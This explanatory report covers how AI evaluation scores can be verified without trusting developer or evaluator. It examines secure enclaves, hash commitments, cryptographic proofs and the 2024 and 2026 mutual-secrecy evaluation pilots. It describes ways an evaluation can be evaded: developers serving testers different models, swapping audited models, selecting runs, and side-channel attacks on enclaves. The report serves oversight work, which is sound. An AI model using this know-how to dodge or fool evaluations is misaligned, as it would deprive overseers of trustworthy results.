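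Kalkar and colleagues want verifiers to look beyond catastrophic risks to how schools, employers and other organisations use AI. They work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, so they could benefit from a wider market, but their complaint about who sets the agenda is fair. They cite a draft bill that Anthropic offered to lawmakers in October, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill 50 or more people. Under such a law, a developer could have helped decide which findings count even if it had no say over who tests its model.

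## Can a score be checked without trusting either side?

A licensed verifier would face the same practical problem as any creator of a hidden test, because the questions and the model have to be on the same computer, and somebody has to control it. If the evaluator sends the questions to the developer, the developer can see them. If the developer instead sends the evaluator its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the evaluator could copy or lose the company's most valuable secret. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe this as a trade-off in which one side, nearly always the evaluator, had to take the risk. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no case in which a developer handed over a leading model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

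Readers have a separate problem because they see only the final score. If a model is open-weight, the evaluator can download it and test it without showing the developer the questions. But *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) points out that everyone else then has to trust the evaluator to have run the test correctly.

The table lists the main ways of checking a score, roughly from the most trust needed to the least:

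| Method | What others can check | Whom they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published transcripts and replays | Whether the grading was right | The publisher, not to have edited or left out any |
| Rerun by another party | Whether the first run was faulty | The second tester, and the developer if it runs the model |
| Fingerprint of the test, published in advance | Whether anyone changed the questions later | The test's owner, for everything else |
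| Secure enclave | Which software produced the answers | The chip makers and whoever verifies the attestation |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether a particular model produced the answers | Nobody for the computation, but the developer sees the questions |

### Checks that need no special hardware

The easiest check is to publish everything the model was asked and everything it answered. Outsiders can then regrade the answers and look for signs that the harness limited the model's performance. Records of long agent runs are tedious to read, so AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that helps evaluators find the parts worth examining. But whoever publishes a transcript can edit it first. Publishing also reveals the questions, so it works best for tests that are already public or retired.

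A digital signature would prevent a publisher from editing a transcript undetected. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has committed to developing a prototype of "provable inference", which would sign a model's outputs so that others could tell where they came from. If each signature covered the question as well as the answer, readers could confirm that a transcript was genuine, but they would still have to trust the publisher not to leave out the failures.

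A rerun by someone else is good at catching honest mistakes, such as the fault that lowered Singapore's score on the school-level word problems. Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that the three teams also used two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, so a bug in one had a good chance of showing up. That exercise was easy to repeat because anyone can download Llama. With a closed model, a second tester has to send the questions to the developer's servers again, and the developer could give the two testers different versions of the model.

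A trusted third party can avoid this by holding both the model and the questions. NIST does so in its sealed testbed, but a developer then has to trust NIST with its model.

A cryptographic hash, the short code that could register a test plan in advance, can also identify the test itself. If a test's owner publishes the hash before testing and the questions after the test is retired, anyone can confirm that the questions match the hash. This would help readers of FrontierMath results, for example, confirm which of the benchmark's several versions produced which score.

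It's better to add a long random string to each question and fingerprint each one separately. Without the random string, people could guess the contents. If a file held only an answer known to be a whole number below a million, a computer could fingerprint all million possibilities in about a second and find the match.

Rajore and colleagues compare each of these fingerprints to a locked box. The owner can't change what is inside after handing it over, but can open one box and leave the others shut. An auditor can therefore choose questions at random and inspect them without seeing the whole test. If only 95% of the questions were sound, the chance of checking 100 and finding no faults would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

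The larger the share of faulty problems in a test, the fewer an auditor needs to sample to find one. At FrontierMath's error rate of 42%, the chance that ten random problems would all be sound was 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. But sampling works only if the auditor can recognise a faulty problem.

### How an enclave protects two secrets

A fingerprint can't stop the developer from reading the questions during the test, but a secure enclave can.

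The manufacturer of an enclave chip builds secret numbers into it and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. If the cloud company removed the memory and examined it, it would find only scrambled data.

To produce the attestation, the system records the fingerprint of each layer of software as it loads, from the startup code to the application, and the chip signs the list. Before sending anything secret, each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of the software it agreed to. Each party also supplies a fresh random number that must appear in the signed attestation, so nobody can reuse an old one.

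The fingerprints are of little use unless the parties know which software each one belongs to. Trask and colleagues therefore want everyone to be able to rebuild each layer from public source code and get an identical file. They make an exception for the chip's lowest-level software, which is secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer.

In a classic puzzle, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. With such a machine, they could write a short program that takes both numbers, outputs who is richer and then deletes everything. Once the attestation shows that the enclave is running this program and nothing else, both can safely enter their numbers.

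An AI evaluation is harder because the program itself contains secrets. The code that runs a model reveals its design, and the evaluator's code may reveal the evaluator's methods. But if one side hides its code, that code could send the other side's data somewhere else, and the other side couldn't tell.

Trask and colleagues let an evaluator approve secret code without reading it, by checking that the code has no way to send the test questions out. They break the code down into ordinary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are not secret in themselves. The parties agree on a list of operations that can't send data over a network, and a program called syft-restrict checks that the hidden sections of the code use nothing else.

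### A rehearsal with nothing to hide

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a simpler version in 2024 with Anthropic and the British institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the trial. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a small public model, instead of one of its own, and the institute supplied five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, instead of a confidential test.

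Writing the evaluation, approving it and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files into the enclave, computing the answers and returning them took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, or about 4%. People spent most of the rest agreeing on what to run.

The rehearsal hid less than a real test would need to. The researcher could see GPT-2's whole design, and Beers and Toner (2025) note in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code. They add that in OpenMined's projects up to then, the model's owner could refuse any question a researcher wanted to ask. An enclave doesn't change this, so they suggest that lawmakers may have to require companies to accept some important research.

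### The pilot with Google DeepMind

On 27 August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such evaluation with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind supplied the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the test ran on Google's cloud. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software the parties used to submit and approve code. MLCommons, a non-profit that produces AI benchmarks, supplied the questions. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) carried out the evaluation. AVERI is a non-profit led by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts about harmful content in Singapore's context.

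MLCommons' questions came from AILuminate, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives harmful answers. MLCommons reports more than 24,000 prompts in twelve hazard categories and has published 1,200 of them as a demonstration. For the pilot, it used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has five main stages:

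1. One party launches the enclave and pays for it. Its only special power is to switch the machine off.
2. Each party asks the enclave for its signed list of software and checks it. If their code has to fit together closely, they can exchange fake versions of the model and questions to practise on.
3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator uploads its questions and evaluation code. Both can black out secret parts of their code.
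4. Each party reviews what it can see of the other's code, along with proof that the hidden parts use only permitted operations. Nothing runs until both approve.
5. The enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party or parties they agreed on beforehand.

Although the host can switch the machine off, it can't see the answers while the test is running, so it wouldn't know when doing so would suppress a bad score.

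The pilot used one NVIDIA H100 GPU (the chip that does most of an AI model's calculations) and an Intel processor that encrypted the rest of the machine's memory. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the responses, which its own staff then graded. The attestation could therefore help show how the model produced its responses, but not whether AVERI graded them correctly. MLCommons normally grades AILuminate with specialised AI models, according to its *Robust Assessment Standard*. Running those models inside the enclave too would extend the attestation to the grades, though AVERI would lose the benefit of human judgment.

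The collaboration published no scores. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a small amount of quantitative data. The pilot is evidence that the method can work, but the public learned nothing from it about how safe Gemini is.

The choice of model made the test easier. The partners call the model "frontier-class", which is generous. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates the preview version to 17 June 2025, so the model was more than a year old by the time of the announcement, and Google had described it as the fastest and cheapest in its family.

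### How far AVERI still had to trust Google

In Google DeepMind's announcement, Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical paper makes a more careful claim. Its basic guarantee is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to work together to break the enclave's protection. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner.

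Trask and colleagues admit three weaknesses that required AVERI to trust Google further:

- Some of the code that ran Gemini was proprietary, and replacing it with open-source parts would have taken too much work. As a result, "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, and outsiders have validated the process for building it. But they can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.
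- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

The third weakness is serious because an attestation is supposed to free the evaluator from relying on the developer's word. Because of this weakness and the uninspected code, AVERI couldn't completely rule out a deliberate attempt by Google to copy the prompts.

The pilot was still much safer than sending the prompts to Gemini on an ordinary server. Such a server can log questions by accident even under zero data retention, but to leak them from the enclave, someone would probably have had to build a hidden way out on purpose. This protection against accidents is most of the benefit for a company that wants to keep its promise but worries about mistakes.

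The 2024 rehearsal was better in one respect, because it ran on a cloud that belonged to neither side:

| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Evaluator | British institute | AVERI, then Singapore's institute |
| Model | GPT-2, public | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, closed |
| Questions | Five rows of public data | Unused AILuminate prompts, then Singapore's private prompts |
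| Cloud | Microsoft's | Google's |
| Attestation services | Microsoft's and NVIDIA's | Google's signed and verified the report |
| Code | Open to both sides | Partly hidden from the evaluator |

An obvious next test would be to run a secret model on secret questions in a third company's cloud. Google would have to trust another company's enclave with its weights. If it refused, evaluators would have good reason to ask why they should trust Google's enclave with their questions.

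Google also had a large part in writing up the pilot. Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, including Andrew Trask, who also lists OpenMined. Google was an early funder of PySyft, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI took no payment for the work and refuses cash from leading AI companies, but MINT reports that it accepts free model use from six developers, including Google DeepMind. The paper describes its weaknesses fairly openly, which counts in its favour, but published attempts by outside security researchers to break the system would be better evidence that it is secure.

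### What secrecy costs

Trask and colleagues put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 article by NVIDIA, which makes the GPU, and did not measure it in the pilot. In Rajore and colleagues' tests on an H100, confidential mode slowed the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 by about 1% and the much smaller BERT-Base by about 18%. Either slowdown would matter little for most evaluations.

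Confidential mode slows a model more when evaluators look inside it. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes tests by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, using enclaves from Tinfoil, which published the article. The largest model tested, GLM-5.1, has about 744 billion parameters and ran on eight GPUs. Confidential mode normally slowed it by about 7%, but by 33% when a tool was recording its activations.

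The difference comes from the link between the computer's main processor and the GPU. The GPU works at nearly full speed in confidential mode, but everything that crosses the link has to be encrypted. Normally the software saves the hundreds of instructions needed for one token and replays them with a single command. The recording tool can't work with replayed instructions, so the processor has to send them one at a time, and encryption slows each one.

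Even 33% understates the full slowdown, because the tool also slows the model outside an enclave. In another of Pour Demain's test configurations, a task took 0.445 seconds with neither the tool nor the enclave and 2.168 seconds with both, nearly five times as long. McCann-Sayles and Verma think better software could recover some of the lost time by slowing only the layers under study.

Size is a harder problem for the leading models. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. The H100 in the pilot has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would need 13 of them. In the GLM-5.1 test, one machine with eight newer GPUs held a very large model, but the biggest models need several machines linked by encrypted connections. Trask and colleagues name linking machines this way as the next milestone. In their report on the 2024 rehearsal, they had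 warned that the timing of messages between linked GPUs could leak information about a model's design, so developers will want that risk addressed first.

Legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing. A standard contract and a standard set of approved software would probably lower the cost of these tests more than any improvement to the chips would.

Enclaves can also fail. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several kinds of attack, including side-channel attacks, which infer a secret from clues such as how long a calculation takes. The paper suggests running the same audit on chips from several makers, so that readers can rely on whichever they trust. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of two chips has an independent 5% chance of being broken. The chance that an attacker could break both,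 and so fake both results, is 0.25%. But breaking either one would be enough to steal the questions or the weights, and the chance of that is almost 10%.

### Using mathematics instead of a trusted chip

Cryptography can remove the need to trust the chip maker. In secure multi-party computation, the developer's and evaluator's computers exchange encrypted messages to compute the result together without revealing either side's data to the other.

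Rajore and colleagues tried this with Llama 2 on 5,153 test items. Each item took 12.3 seconds, compared with 0.054 seconds in an enclave, so the whole test would take nearly 18 hours instead of about five minutes. The two computers would also have to exchange about 199 terabytes of data, while the enclave needed 26 gigabytes. Llama 2 is far smaller than today's leading models, so the method is a long way from working on them. The most efficient versions also assume that both sides know the model's architecture and follow the procedure honestly.

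A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. A developer could publish a fingerprint of its model's weights, run the model, and attach a proof that those weights produced the answers. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip. Schnabl and colleagues say this approach is orders of magnitude slower.

Besides being slow, a zero-knowledge proof of this kind can't keep a test hidden from the developer, who needs the questions to compute the answers and the proof. It would work best for a public test, where the worry is that the developer ran a different model from the one it named.

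### What a perfect enclave would leave open

Even if the chips never failed and both sides could inspect all the code, an evaluator would not know whether customers get the model it tested. Beers and Toner mention that a company could swap an audited model for an unaudited one.

Schnabl and colleagues designed a system to prevent this. After an audit, the enclave publishes a signed record in a public log, linking the score to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer later uses the model, a second enclave checks that the model's weights match the record before the model answers. Readers could then check the link between model and score, whereas the Google pilot's procedure is designed to convince the two parties.

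Schnabl and colleagues' prototype ran the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compressed to fit in memory, on ordinary processors. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. (The paper's summary gives a ratio of 21.7, which matches its figures for ordinary processors without an enclave.) The researchers expect GPUs with enclave features to remove most of that cost.

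The compressed model scored 51.4% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Some of the gap came from other differences in the setup, but the gap still shows why an audit of one version may not apply to another. The system can prove that a developer made the compressed model from the original, but not that the two behave alike.

For this to work, a developer would have to serve all its customers from enclaves, a much bigger commitment than one test. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods, and that developers have their own reason to want such proof, to guard against tampering by insiders. Until developers offer it, an evaluator could send a few hundred harmless prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the answers. This would expose a completely different model but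 could miss a small change.

Question quality is another gap, and secrecy makes it worse. A developer that can't see a question can't object that it is badly worded or that the grader misunderstood the answer. It also can't easily fix a problem if it learns only that its model failed on some prompts about self-harm. Random inspection by a third-party auditor would help catch bad questions and grading mistakes. Rajore and colleagues note that an enclave can check the questions against the fingerprints the auditor saw, so the owner couldn't show the auditor a good test and then use a bad one.

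An attestation also shows which harness ran, but not whether the harness was any good. GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 could both have come with valid attestations. Sealing the machine limits what evaluators can test. An agent can't use the live web from an enclave with no outside connection, and a simulated company network like AISI's would have to fit inside the enclave.

A single attestation also doesn't show how many times the developer ran the test, so the developer could still choose which results to publish unless the public log recorded every run.

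Finally, the evaluator may be biased, and the name "double-blind" is misleading on this point. In a double-blind medical trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who received the real drug, and in double-blind peer review, authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Google and AVERI knew whom they were working with. Each side was blind to the other's secrets, so the name is defensible, but "mutual secrecy", a phrase Trask and colleagues also use, describes the method better.

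The difference matters because AVERI's staff judged the responses themselves. AVERI also had representatives in the MLCommons working groups that wrote AILuminate's rules for what counts as a violation. Those groups also have members from AI developers, including Amazon and Anthropic, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*. Nothing suggests that any of them treated Gemini unfairly, but the enclave couldn't have detected it if they had. Evaluators could reduce the risk by mixing responses from several companies' models and removing the models' names before grading.
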